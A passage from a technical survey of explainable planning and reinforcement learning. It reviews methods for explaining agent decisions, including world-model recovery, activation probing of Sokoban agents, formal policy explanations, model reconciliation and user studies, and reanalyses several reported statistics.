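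One of his examples is a self-driving car that swerves into another vehicle and should be able to explain that this was the only way to avoid a jaywalker. A preference account could show that swerving was better than hitting the jaywalker, but this would be true even if the car had never detected the jaywalker and had swerved because of a faulty sensor. An accident investigator therefore needs the process account, while a driving instructor who wants to know the right maneuver does not.

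### Whether a policy contains a model

Many reinforcement learning agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions to take without a separate component that predicts what those actions will do. If such an agent has no model, even an account of its preferences has to come from a simulator built by someone else. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent nevertheless contains a model of its environment.

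Their theorem covers agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment must meet these conditions:

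- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can observe the state fully.
- The probabilities of the transitions don't change over time.
- Every state can be reached from every other state.

The agent's policy must also be deterministic. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can calculate an estimate *P̂* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

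|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for *n* greater than 1. The method gives the agent either-or goals and watches what it does. Suppose a robot can open a sticky door with some unknown probability. One could offer it a choice between two goals, "the door opens in at most 30 of 100 attempts" and "the door opens in more than 30", and have each goal begin with a different action. A competent agent will usually pursue the likelier goal, so its opening action gives away which side of 30 percent the probability is on. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows it down.

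The bound is loose unless the agent can handle long goals. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the error can be as large as 0.11 at a depth of 50 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,000. The relative error can be larger for rare transitions. At a depth of 50, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.01 can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about it.

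Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must achieve its goal with its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. An agent can be optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

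The theorem doesn't settle the question for the agents in this field. It requires that every state be reachable from every other, but in Sokoban a player can't undo pushing a box into a corner. It also requires that the agent can achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent that has only learned to fetch one key hasn't shown that it can. Richens and colleagues point out that even where the theorem applies, it proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

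The recovered model is also a model of the real environment, not of the environment as the agent possibly mistakenly represents it, so an explanation drawn from it would again describe the task. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover the agent's own model if one assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has an internal model and acts on it, which a process account would have to establish.

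Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide evidence that a network can predict very well without learning the rules that govern what it predicts. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

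The general version of this test, an inductive-bias probe, involves training a network on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then checking how it fills in the remaining answers. When the number of states is finite, the two scores are the probability that the network gives the same answer for two inputs with the same state and the probability that it gives different answers for two inputs with different states.

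Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained to predict the next move in records of Othello games. About 90 percent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not strengthened the network's tendency to generalize by board position.

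The networks tended to merge boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. A game-playing agent could similarly merge "skull on the left" and "ledge on the left" into a single situation in which it shouldn't walk left. It would act correctly in both cases, but a separate explanation for each would draw a distinction that its network doesn't make.

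These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks predicted sequences rather than pursuing goals with many steps. In addition, the probe measures how a network learns new tasks, so it might miss a good model that the network uses for its original task but doesn't draw on during the additional training. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence for or against a particular agent having a good model, so it makes sense to look inside the agent.

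### Reading and editing a plan in the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a model-free agent that plays Sokoban with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network whose memory is a grid that matches the board. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

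The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers for each were the four directions and "never". Each classifier took 32 numbers as input and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a plan by itself. Classifiers trained on the picture of the board instead of the activations did much worse.

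The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

A classifier can decode information that a network never uses, as the work on TCAV showed, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. If *g* is the activation vector for a square and *w_k* is the classifier's vector for direction *k*, they replaced *g* with

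*g*′ = *g* + *w_k*

They did this in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained classifiers, scaled to a similar length.

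| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Control | Route of a box | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind were made from 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections, and the control results for the agent's own route varied widely between runs. The differences are still large enough to show that the decoded plan influences what the agent does. This is evidence for a process account, and the precondition search provides no comparable evidence. However, the decoded concepts describe where the agent will go without explaining why it prefers the short route.

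In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining how such a plan arises. They studied another DRC agent, whose layers have 96 channels in total. A channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. They inspected all the channels and identified 59 that represent future movements, which they call path channels. For instance, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

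When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels doesn't account for the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

The researchers also changed the path channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to make the agent take a different action. They succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases with the channels for boxes and 53.2 percent with those for the agent. With classifier vectors like Bush and colleagues', the rates were 82.5 and 20.7 percent, respectively. The agent's channels had less influence because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box. These figures are for single actions, so they aren't comparable with the success rates for whole routes in the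 table.

The weights that connect the channels turned out to work somewhat like a planning model:

1. The network marks a first move next to boxes, targets and the agent.

2. Other weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction. This extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it represents how a move changes a position.

3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a route from running through them.

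4. The negative values travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.

5. Where routes conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the others.

In PDDL, the copying would correspond to the effect of a move, and the negative values at walls to the precondition that the next square is free. When the researchers multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is only one level, but one would expect this kind of result if they had understood the mechanism correctly.

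For this agent, "the box can't go right because there is a wall" could be both a preference account and a process account. Researchers could test this by removing the negative signal at the wall and checking whether the planned route then runs into the wall. Nobody has yet done the same for the concepts users supplied in Sokoban-switch. Researchers could train a DRC agent on that game, look for "switch on" in its activations, flip it, and check whether the plan gains or loses a trip to the switch.

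This analysis takes much more work than sampling a simulator, and it may depend on the network's design. The layout of the DRC's memory matches the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed their main findings on four more agents of the same design but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of a different type and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

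### Rules about the policy

Other methods describe which actions a policy chooses without examining the network's internals. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah that uses logical formulas over high-level concepts to summarize the states in which a policy selects an action. Inductive logic programming can produce similar summaries by searching for general rules that fit examples and background facts.

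A rule like "the agent jumps when the skull is on the left" describes the agent, and one can check it against the agent's choices. But for the two agents that jump over the skull, this rule and "the agent jumps at this spot" would both match ordinary play perfectly, so past behavior can't show which rule will hold when the skull moves. To distinguish the rules, the test states would have to include the changed situations in the table.

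Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, avoid this problem by checking every possible state. They explain a whole sequence of actions by finding facts about the starting state that guarantee it. A set of facts *z* explains the actions *a*₁, …, *a_n* of a policy π if

for every state *s*: *z* ⊆ *s* ⇒ π*ⁿ*(*s*) = *a*₁, …, *a_n*

where π*ⁿ*(*s*) is the sequence of *n* actions that the policy chooses when it starts from *s*. The explanation is minimal if removing any fact would break the guarantee.

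In their example, Yvette needs to take a toll road. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home without cash or a pass. Her policy has four rules, and the first one that applies decides:

1. If she has cash or a pass, or is already past the toll gate, she drives toward her destination.
2. If she isn't at a cash machine, she drives to one.
3. If it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise she buys a pass online.

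So she drives to the machine, withdraws cash, and goes on to the toll gate and her destination. To explain this, the software starts with all the facts and tries to remove them one at a time. "Friday" can go, because no decision depends on the day. If either "no cash" or "no pass" were removed, she might drive straight to the toll gate, so both stay. Her location stays, since she would skip the first drive if she were already at the machine. Removing "sunny" doesn't affect the first decision, but at the machine she might then buy a pass, so "sunny" stays too.

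This kind of explanation is valuable because it includes the sunshine. Withdrawing cash doesn't require good weather, so a search for preconditions would never report it. Its presence in a minimal explanation shows that the policy depends on the weather, which is odd, and the user can then question that dependence.

Selvey and colleagues prove that the software can check the decisions one by one instead of putting a copy of the neural network for every action into one large set of constraints, which quickly becomes impractical. After each action, the software works out which facts are still certain and uses a solver to check whether any state with those facts would lead to a different decision. It can stop tracking a removed fact once an action overwrites it, as withdrawing cash does with "no cash". The number of checks is at most the number of actions times the number of facts, or 600 for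 a plan with 20 actions and 30 facts.

These guarantees require a complete planning model in readable terms, which users of an inscrutable model don't have. They also cover every combination of facts, including ones that could never occur, so an explanation may contain a fact that matters only in an impossible situation. The explanation reliably shows what the policy's choices depend on. It doesn't show how the network calculates those choices or, as a preference account would, whether they are good.

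### Agents that have to decide through concepts

An agent can also have a concept bottleneck, a layer that estimates the user's concepts and passes only these estimates to the part that chooses an action. The concepts are then part of the decision process by design.

A poor vocabulary can limit how well the agent plays. This hardly mattered for LICORICE's agents in DoorKey. In the simplified version of *Kangaroo*, agents scored far higher when they could adjust their concepts' definitions, but some concepts then no longer meant what their names suggested.

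A bottleneck can also pass on information that the concepts' names don't describe. Suppose the layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "skull on the left". The network could learn to output 0.91 when the skull is two steps away and 0.97 when it is one step away, and the rest of the agent could use the difference to time its jump. A user would read both numbers as "yes" and miss that the decision depended on distance. One way to detect this is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the rest of the agent. If the agent then plays noticeably worse, it was using information in the decimals, though the drop alone doesn't show whether that information was distance or the classifier's uncertainty.

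A concept can pass through the bottleneck without affecting a particular decision. This is easy to test by changing only the concept's value and rerunning the last part of the agent, as with the bread in Wen and colleagues' kitchen. In an ordinary network, one must first find the concept in the activations, as Bush and colleagues had to do.

### Reasons that an agent gives in words

An agent built on a language model can answer "why did you do that?" directly, without any classifiers or symbolic model. But its answer is also generated text, and nothing in how the agent generates it ensures that it matches the calculation that selected the action. The answer could be the kind of plausible rationalization that Langley rejects. He notes that people's accounts of their own decisions are also seldom perfect, though they often offer some insight.

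The user can test such an answer the same way as a learned precondition. If an agent gives the skull as its reason for jumping, the user can remove the skull and run the agent again from the same position. If it still jumps but gives a different reason, the original answer was at best incomplete. Repeating this over many decisions would show how often the stated reasons affect the action, which is more informative than how convincing they sound.

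## Which explainable-planning methods work on a learned symbolic model

Most explanation methods in planning research only need a description of the task, so a learned symbolic model could support them even if it reveals little about the agent. But these methods were developed for complete models written by people, and a model learned from samples may consist of a single precondition. Whether a method still works depends on how much of the model it uses and whether errors in the learned part affect its explanations.

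| Method | What it needs | Does a sampled, partial model supply it? | Where researchers have demonstrated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuting a foil | One missing precondition, or a lower bound on the cost | Yes | Seven foils in two games |
| Causal links | Preconditions and effects of the plan's actions | Only with extra learning | Hand-written models |
| Model reconciliation | The agent's model and the user's model in the same vocabulary | Part of the agent's model, none of the user's | Hand-written models |
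| Changing the task until the agent acts as expected | A task that software can alter, and a way to retrain the agent | In part | Trained agents in 12 environments |
| Showing that no plan exists | A claim about every reachable state | No | Hand-written models |
| Simplifying the model | A complete, readable model | No | 63 planning problems with readable models |

Refuting a foil, the alternative plan a user proposes, is the easiest method to apply to a learned symbolic model. A plan fails if any one of its steps fails, so the software needs to learn only enough of the model to show that one step fails.

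### Causal links

A causal link explains what an action contributes to a plan. If a user asks why the character picks up the key, the software can answer that this makes "holding the key" true, which is a precondition for opening the door later. An action *a* has a causal link to a later action *b* through a concept *c* if *a* makes *c* true, *b* has *c* as a precondition, and no action in between makes *c* false.

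The foil method doesn't learn effects, but explaining one plan doesn't require a general model of them. The software could run the plan, apply the classifiers before and after each step, and record what changes. It would also have to search for the preconditions of the later action, starting with the concepts that were true just before it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a similar approach, demonstrating the agent's plan and listing the concepts that hold at each step, but they didn't test it.

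Classifier errors would be a problem here too. A plan with 20 steps passes through 21 states, so ten classifiers produce 210 readings. At the average error rate for *Montezuma's Revenge*, 0.28 percent, the chance of at least one misreading is about 45 percent if errors are independent. A concept misread in the middle of the plan seems to change and then change back, so the software records two false effects. Very common concepts could also cause false links, because they are hard to rule out as preconditions. The software would then treat whichever action last made such a concept true as the source of the precondition.

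Verma and colleagues' interrogation algorithm learns models of the whole agent that include effects, so software could read causal links directly from them if the user's concepts have exact definitions.

### Model reconciliation

Model reconciliation treats a user's surprise as a sign that the user's model of the task differs from the agent's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the usual aim as giving the fewest corrections that make the user accept the plan. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) puts this in terms of model parameters, such as the probability or cost of an action's outcome. An explanation changes a set of these parameters in the user's model to the agent's values, and it succeeds if the agent's policy is optimal in the corrected model.

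Suppose a user of *Montezuma's Revenge* wrongly believes that the character can walk through the skull and that it can't climb ladders while holding the key. If the user asks why the character doesn't walk left, the software needs to correct only the belief about the skull.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe their foil method as the special case where the user's model is empty. The software assumes that the user knows none of the preconditions, so it never has to estimate what the user believes, but it may tell people things they already know. A user may also know the rules but be wrong about the current state, for example by knowing that the skull is deadly but thinking that the character is carrying a sword. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) addresses mistakes about the state by reconciling reports about it, and objects that work on model reconciliation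 assumes the true state of the world is known in advance.

Full model reconciliation requires the user's model to be expressed in the same concepts as the agent's. That model must include what the user thinks each action requires, not just a list of concepts. For one screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, asking about every concept-action pair would take 10 × 18 = 180 questions for preconditions alone. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes it as unrealistic to expect people to provide their entire mental model, and has the robot infer it through dialogue. Another option is a conformant explanation, which works for every model the user might plausibly have. The foil also provides evidence about the user's model, since someone who suggests walking left probably doesn't expect the skull to prevent it.

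A sampled model also limits what the software can correct. After hearing about the skull, the user may think of another plan that looks better than the agent's, and the software must then search for another precondition or cost bound. A conversation about several foils could therefore approach full reconciliation one correction at a time. Reconciliation would be much harder for a whole policy. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* points out that explaining a policy may require justifying its choices in extremely unlikely states, and samples taken near one plan would include few of those.

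### Changing the task until the agent agrees with the user

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents software that alters the task until the agent does what the user expected. The alteration serves as the explanation. In the paper's example, a taxi drives to a gas station before it picks up a passenger. The user doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel and expects it to go straight to the passenger. The software first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still goes to the gas station. The software then removes the fuel requirement and retrains the taxi, and the taxi heads for the passenger, so the fuel requirement explains the detour.

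The user's expectation is a partial policy π̃, which gives an action for some of the states. An alteration explains the agent's behavior if, in each of those states,

π′(φ(*s*)) = ψ(π̃(*s*))

Here π′ is the policy the agent learns in the altered task, and φ and ψ translate the original states and actions into that task. The software searches for the smallest alteration that meets this condition. It can drop preconditions, state variables, or effects that make facts false. If actions have random outcomes, it can also keep only an action's most likely outcome or let the agent choose the outcome.

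The search takes a lot of computation because the agent has to learn a policy for every alteration. With 20 possible changes, applied up to three at a time, there are 1,350 combinations. Finkelstein and colleagues reduced the work by starting from the policy the agent had already learned and by testing changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, the software doesn't test removing them one by one. This shortcut can miss an explanation, since removing one wall might matter even if removing all of them doesn't.

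The tests covered agents trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms in 12 environments, some of which involved chance or several agents. The version without shortcuts matched the expected policies most closely, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. Even in the single-agent environment where the fastest version did worst, the retrained agent matched the expected action in 84 percent of the relevant states.

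Finkelstein and colleagues say their method generalizes the foil method to tasks that involve chance and to changes other than dropped preconditions. It also involves the agent more directly, because it checks how the agent's own learning algorithm responds to each change. This shows what the agent would have learned in a different task, but not how its current network chooses an action.

The experiments are weaker evidence for agents whose states people can't read. The method assumes that the explanation software knows the state variables, and seven of the environments came with PDDL descriptions. Only three required the software to learn the transitions before it could work out the preconditions. The expected policies came from a planner with incomplete information, so the tests don't show whether the method can handle what real users expect.

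Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used a model that the agent had learned. Their agents were based on DreamerV3, a system that trains a neural network to predict what each action will lead to. The researchers added a second network that predicts what came before, and trained it on the same experiences in reverse order. The explanation takes three steps:

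1. The user names the action they expected.

2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would lead to.

3. The reverse model generates a picture of the state that should have come before it.

In the test world, agents had to make coffee from unusual ingredients such as lava, after the researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object. The generated picture is meant to show the scene in which the agent would have taken the expected action. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that small changes would make it fail. This probably made the explanations easier to produce, because an agent trained on many layouts might have no single scene to compare with the current one.

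The explanation is a picture, so the user still has to work out which difference matters. Concept classifiers could list the differences in words if they work on generated pictures, but Singh and colleagues didn't try this. The reverse model learns which states tend to come before others, so running the policy on the generated state would also help check that it picks the expected action.

Other recent methods explain a trained policy without learning preconditions or effects, so planning tools can't build on their results. *BXRL* (2026) describes a search for the smallest change to a policy that would change its behavior by a given amount. For a driving agent that collides too often, the smallest change might be to slow down more when another vehicle is close ahead. Several changes can be equally small, so the result may depend on where the search starts. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions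 to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues add random disturbances to a policy's actions and learn a simplified causal model of how the disturbances affect the total reward. They tested this on a pendulum and a table tennis robot.

### Showing that no plan exists

When the agent says it can't do a task and the user asks why, the explanation has to rule out every possible plan, rather than refute a single foil.

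No number of failed attempts can prove that a goal is unreachable. If each random walk has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a route to the goal, 1,000 walks will all miss it 37 percent of the time. A proof has to use general rules. For example, the character can't open the door if opening it always requires a key and no action produces one. Both rules must hold in every state the character can reach, not just in states near one plan.

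Errors in sampled preconditions make the problem worse because they tend to make a task look harder than it is. If a planner's model contains a false precondition, like the one in Stern and Juba's delivery example, the planner may find no plan even though one exists.

Proving that no plan exists requires a model that allows at least everything the agent can do. The permissive model that Aineto and Scala's program learns is a better starting point, because it contains only the preconditions that failures have established. If no plan exists even in this model, the task is impossible, provided that the model includes all useful effects, the classifiers make no mistakes, and the same preconditions apply throughout the task. These conditions are hard to meet, and a local model isn't designed to meet the last one.

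### Simplifying a model for the listener

A complete model can be too complicated to serve as an explanation, even in familiar words. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, give the example of a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. The robot can't make the batter because it has no whisk. Its model also includes the movements of its arm and the chance that something slips, but these details are irrelevant to the explanation.

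Their software looks for a simpler model that still supports the answer. A transformation *f* is sound for a claim κ if

*f*(*M*) satisfies κ ⇒ *M* satisfies κ

where *M* is the original model. The claim can be that no policy costs less than a certain amount, that no policy can reach the goal, or that no policy reaches it with more than a certain probability. The paper covers four transformations:

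- **Dropping facts.** The software deletes a fact throughout the model and merges outcomes that no longer differ. In the example, mixing produces batter with probability 0.5, batter with bubbles with probability 0.25, and no batter otherwise. Without the fact about bubbles, mixing produces batter with probability 0.75. If the merged outcomes have different costs, the software keeps the lowest.
- **Removing chance.** The software replaces an action that has several outcomes with several actions that have one certain outcome each, as if the robot could choose.
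- **Choosing an earlier goal.** The new goal is a landmark, a fact that must become true on every route to the original goal. Having batter is a landmark for baking a cake.
- **Removing what the agent can't reach.** The robot is in a home, so the software can leave out an industrial mixer that only works in a factory.

These transformations can make the task easier but never harder, so they never raise the minimum cost or lower the best chance of success. If the robot can't make batter in the easier version, it can't bake a cake in the original. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati show that all four transformations are sound for all three kinds of claim.

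The software starts with a model that contains only the facts in the goal and adds other facts until the claim holds. Then it tries the other three transformations and keeps each one only if the claim still holds. The aim is to minimize the effort a person needs to check the claim, but nobody has a good formula for that effort, so the software uses substitutes such as the time an automatic solver takes.

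The researchers tested this on existing planning problems, some of which they modified. The table gives averages, with times in seconds.

| Claim | Domain | Problems | Model size, before and after | Solver time, before and after | Time to find the simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | Blocksworld | 5 | 67 → 25 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 97 |
| Minimum cost | Elevators | 12 | 75 → 8 | 58 → 1.1 | 10 |
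| Minimum cost | Zenotravel | 5 | 81 → 26 | 534 → 1.3 | 11,357 |
| Goal impossible | Bottleneck | 12 | 145 → 116 | 60 → 1.6 | 56 |
| Success not certain | Blocksworld with a limited horizon | 5 | 115 → 63 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 6,477 |
| Success not certain | Drive | 15 | 422 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Success not certain | Exploding Blocksworld | 9 | 77 → 19 | 54 → 0.2 | 12 |

The models got smaller in every domain, and solving them got faster in all but Drive. But finding the simpler model could take much longer than solving the original problem. In Zenotravel it took more than three hours on average, compared with about nine minutes for the original. The tests of minimum cost always used a threshold of 5, which may have been easy to establish with few facts. A tighter limit would probably require a more detailed model.

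The method needs a readable model. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati suggest that methods like the foil method could first convert an unreadable model into a readable one, but the foil method learns only the part of the model it needs to refute one plan. Even a complete learned model wouldn't inherit the guarantee, which covers only the step from the readable model to the simpler one. Preconditions estimated from samples can be too strict, and cost bounds estimated from samples can be too high. Both errors make the task look harder than it is, and the guarantee holds only if that never happens.

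The two methods also differ in how they focus on one part of the task. The guarantee requires that part to include every state the best policies can reach from the start, which short random walks around a plan don't ensure.

### Chance, hidden information and longer actions

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the foil method only on deterministic games in which the software could read the full state and each action was a single move. They describe how to extend the method to other settings but did not test these extensions.

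**Chance.** Their suggestion of explaining the foil's worst, best or most likely run can mislead when the question is about cost. Suppose the agent's plan always costs 20, while the foil costs 10 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. The foil's worst run costs five times as much as the agent's plan, but the foil costs 19 on average, so the agent should switch to it. A fair explanation must compare expected costs, as Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati's method does. Finkelstein and colleagues' tests included tasks with chance, and QACE and PCML learn the probabilities of outcomes, but none of these methods calculates a bound on the cost of a user's foil.

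**Hidden information and concepts about the past.** If the current state doesn't determine whether a concept holds, the classifier would take a history of states and actions, or of observations, as input. Suppose the switch in Sokoban-switch is initially off and doesn't change color when turned on. A picture of the board would no longer show whether the switch is on, but the history would, because the switch is on after an odd number of visits. Once the classifier has determined whether the switch is on, "switch on" can serve as an ordinary precondition.

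The software would have to track the history while it samples, including what happened before each random walk began. A full symbolic model could also need extra concepts. For example, to predict when "has stood still for three steps" will become true, the model has to represent how long the character has already stood still. The precondition search avoids this difficulty because it doesn't predict how concepts change.

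People may think in longer actions than the controller uses, such as picking up a cup. For these cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using options, which are short policies that reinforcement learning agents can treat as single actions. An option's precondition describes the set of states in which it can start, and its cost is the expected total cost of its steps until it ends.

If nobody has defined the options, the software could learn to recognize "picking up the cup" in recordings of the robot. The precondition search could use these recordings, since it only needs examples where the action worked. But recognizing an action doesn't enable the software to perform it, so it couldn't run a foil that includes picking up the cup at a different time.

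Researchers have tested other methods on longer actions. The capability-discovery program learned descriptions of achievements that take several keystrokes, such as defeating Ganon, and SkillWrapper learned the preconditions and effects of a robot's built-in skills. These results suggest that symbolic descriptions of longer actions can be learned, but neither method produces cost bounds or a measure of confidence in its explanations.

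### How much has carried over

In 2021, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argued that planning researchers were overlooking a practical use for their explanation tools. They proposed translating the relevant part of an unreadable model into PDDL so that existing PDDL explanation tools could be used on it, much as planning programs often translate a problem into a form that existing software can solve.

They also suggested saving the preconditions learned for earlier questions and combining them into a fuller model. This would reduce sampling, but the preconditions may come from different regions. For example, the first screen's rule about the skull would be wrong in a model of the whole game. The software would therefore have to store the region with each precondition.

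Baier and colleagues, including Sreedharan, found in their overview that little reconciliation work had reached reinforcement learning by 2026. They attribute the fields' different priorities to the information available to their systems and to which problems seem most urgent. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report on a 2024 seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues add that researchers have developed their terms and concepts in isolation from other fields. Methods from outside planning have also had limited use in reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations there only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

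Closer contact between the fields would help with some of this, such as causal links, which seem to need only a modest extension of the foil method. Reconciliation and proofs of impossibility also need new methods, because reconciliation requires the user's mental model and a proof of impossibility must hold for every state, which samples alone can't show.

The seminar's planning group listed three things that people may need explained: the plan, the model and the planning algorithm. A learned symbolic model can help explain the plan and the task. But like any model of the task, it contains no record of the algorithm's search, so it can't explain, for example, which options the agent considered or why it stopped looking.

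## What people understood in user studies

A correct explanation only matters if people can use it. Someone who reads that the character can't walk left because of the skull might simply like the explanation. They might learn the task and get past the skull themselves. They might get better at predicting what the agent will do, such as whether it will avoid a skull on another screen. Or they might follow the agent's plan when it is good and overrule it when it isn't.

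An explanation can help a person play the game without helping them understand the agent. A true rule about the skull, for example, gives the wrong idea of an agent that jumps at a memorized spot. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only people's opinions, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with an explanation. Many researchers measure neither. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included user studies.

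### Which explanation people prefer

Sreedharan and colleagues asked 40 students to choose the more useful of two explanations of why a foil was worse than the agent's plan. Half of the students judged explanations of failed foils from *Montezuma's Revenge*. One explanation showed the state where the foil failed and stated that the action was impossible there. The other gave the missing precondition, and 19 of the 20 students chose it.

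The other 20 students judged the high-cost Sokoban foils. The simple explanation listed the exact cost of every step, while the other linked costs to concepts, in the form "costs at least 10". The main text reports that 16 students chose the concept-based explanation, but the appendix reports 14. Students also rated the completeness of the explanation they chose from 1 to 5, and the concept-based ones averaged 3.214. That average is possible with 14 whole-number ratings (45/14) but not with 16, so 14 is probably the right number.

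The difference affects the conclusion. The p-value here is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if every student had chosen by flipping a coin.

| Students who chose the concepts | Reported p-value | Exact one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions: 19 of 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.00002 |
| Costs: 16 of 20 (main text) | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Costs: 14 of 20 (appendix) | – | 0.058 |

The first reported p-value can't be right for this test, because the smallest possible value, if all 20 students had agreed, is 1/2²⁰, or about 0.000001. The preference for preconditions is still very strong, but the preference for cost concepts, shared by 14 students, just misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

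The comparison for preconditions was also a weak test, because the simple explanation gave no reason for the failure. The result shows that people want a reason, but not whether they prefer this kind to another. The chosen explanations didn't fully satisfy them. Completeness ratings averaged 3.47 for preconditions and 3.21 for costs, and the few students who commented on the precondition explanations mostly wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked in the failed state.

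### Learning to play Sokoban-switch

In a second study, Sreedharan and colleagues had students play the version of Sokoban-switch where the box doesn't move until the switch is on. Whenever a player tried an impossible action, the game showed an explanation and started over. One group saw the missing precondition in words, and the other saw a saliency map. The researchers asked players to finish within three minutes and promised bonuses for the fastest.

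| Explanation | Players | Average time in seconds | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 ± 13 | 36 ± 10 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 ± 62 | 53 ± 11 |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the reported p-values are 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps. A few people may account for much of the large difference in time. If all 25 players in the second group had finished within the 180-second limit, the interval around their average could not be wider than about ±33 seconds, so some must have gone well over. The step counts are probably a better guide to the size of the effect, and there the saliency group needed 47 percent more steps.

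Both groups had studied five concepts beforehand and taken a quiz on them. This doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it makes the study a poor test of whether people understand the concepts without training. The participants were students, and they hadn't supplied the concepts themselves, as users of the method are supposed to. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants didn't confirm they had looked at the explanation. Dropping people after the groups have formed can distort a comparison if one kind of explanation is easier to ignore.

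### What a saliency map can and can't show

The maps in this study came from a method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed for game-playing networks:

1. Blur a small patch of the game image *I* to get a slightly different image *I*′.

2. Run the agent's network on both images and compare its outputs, *f*(*I*) and *f*(*I*′). The output can be the network's scores for the possible actions or its estimate of future reward.

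3. Give the patch the score *S* = ½ ‖*f*(*I*) − *f*(*I*′)‖².

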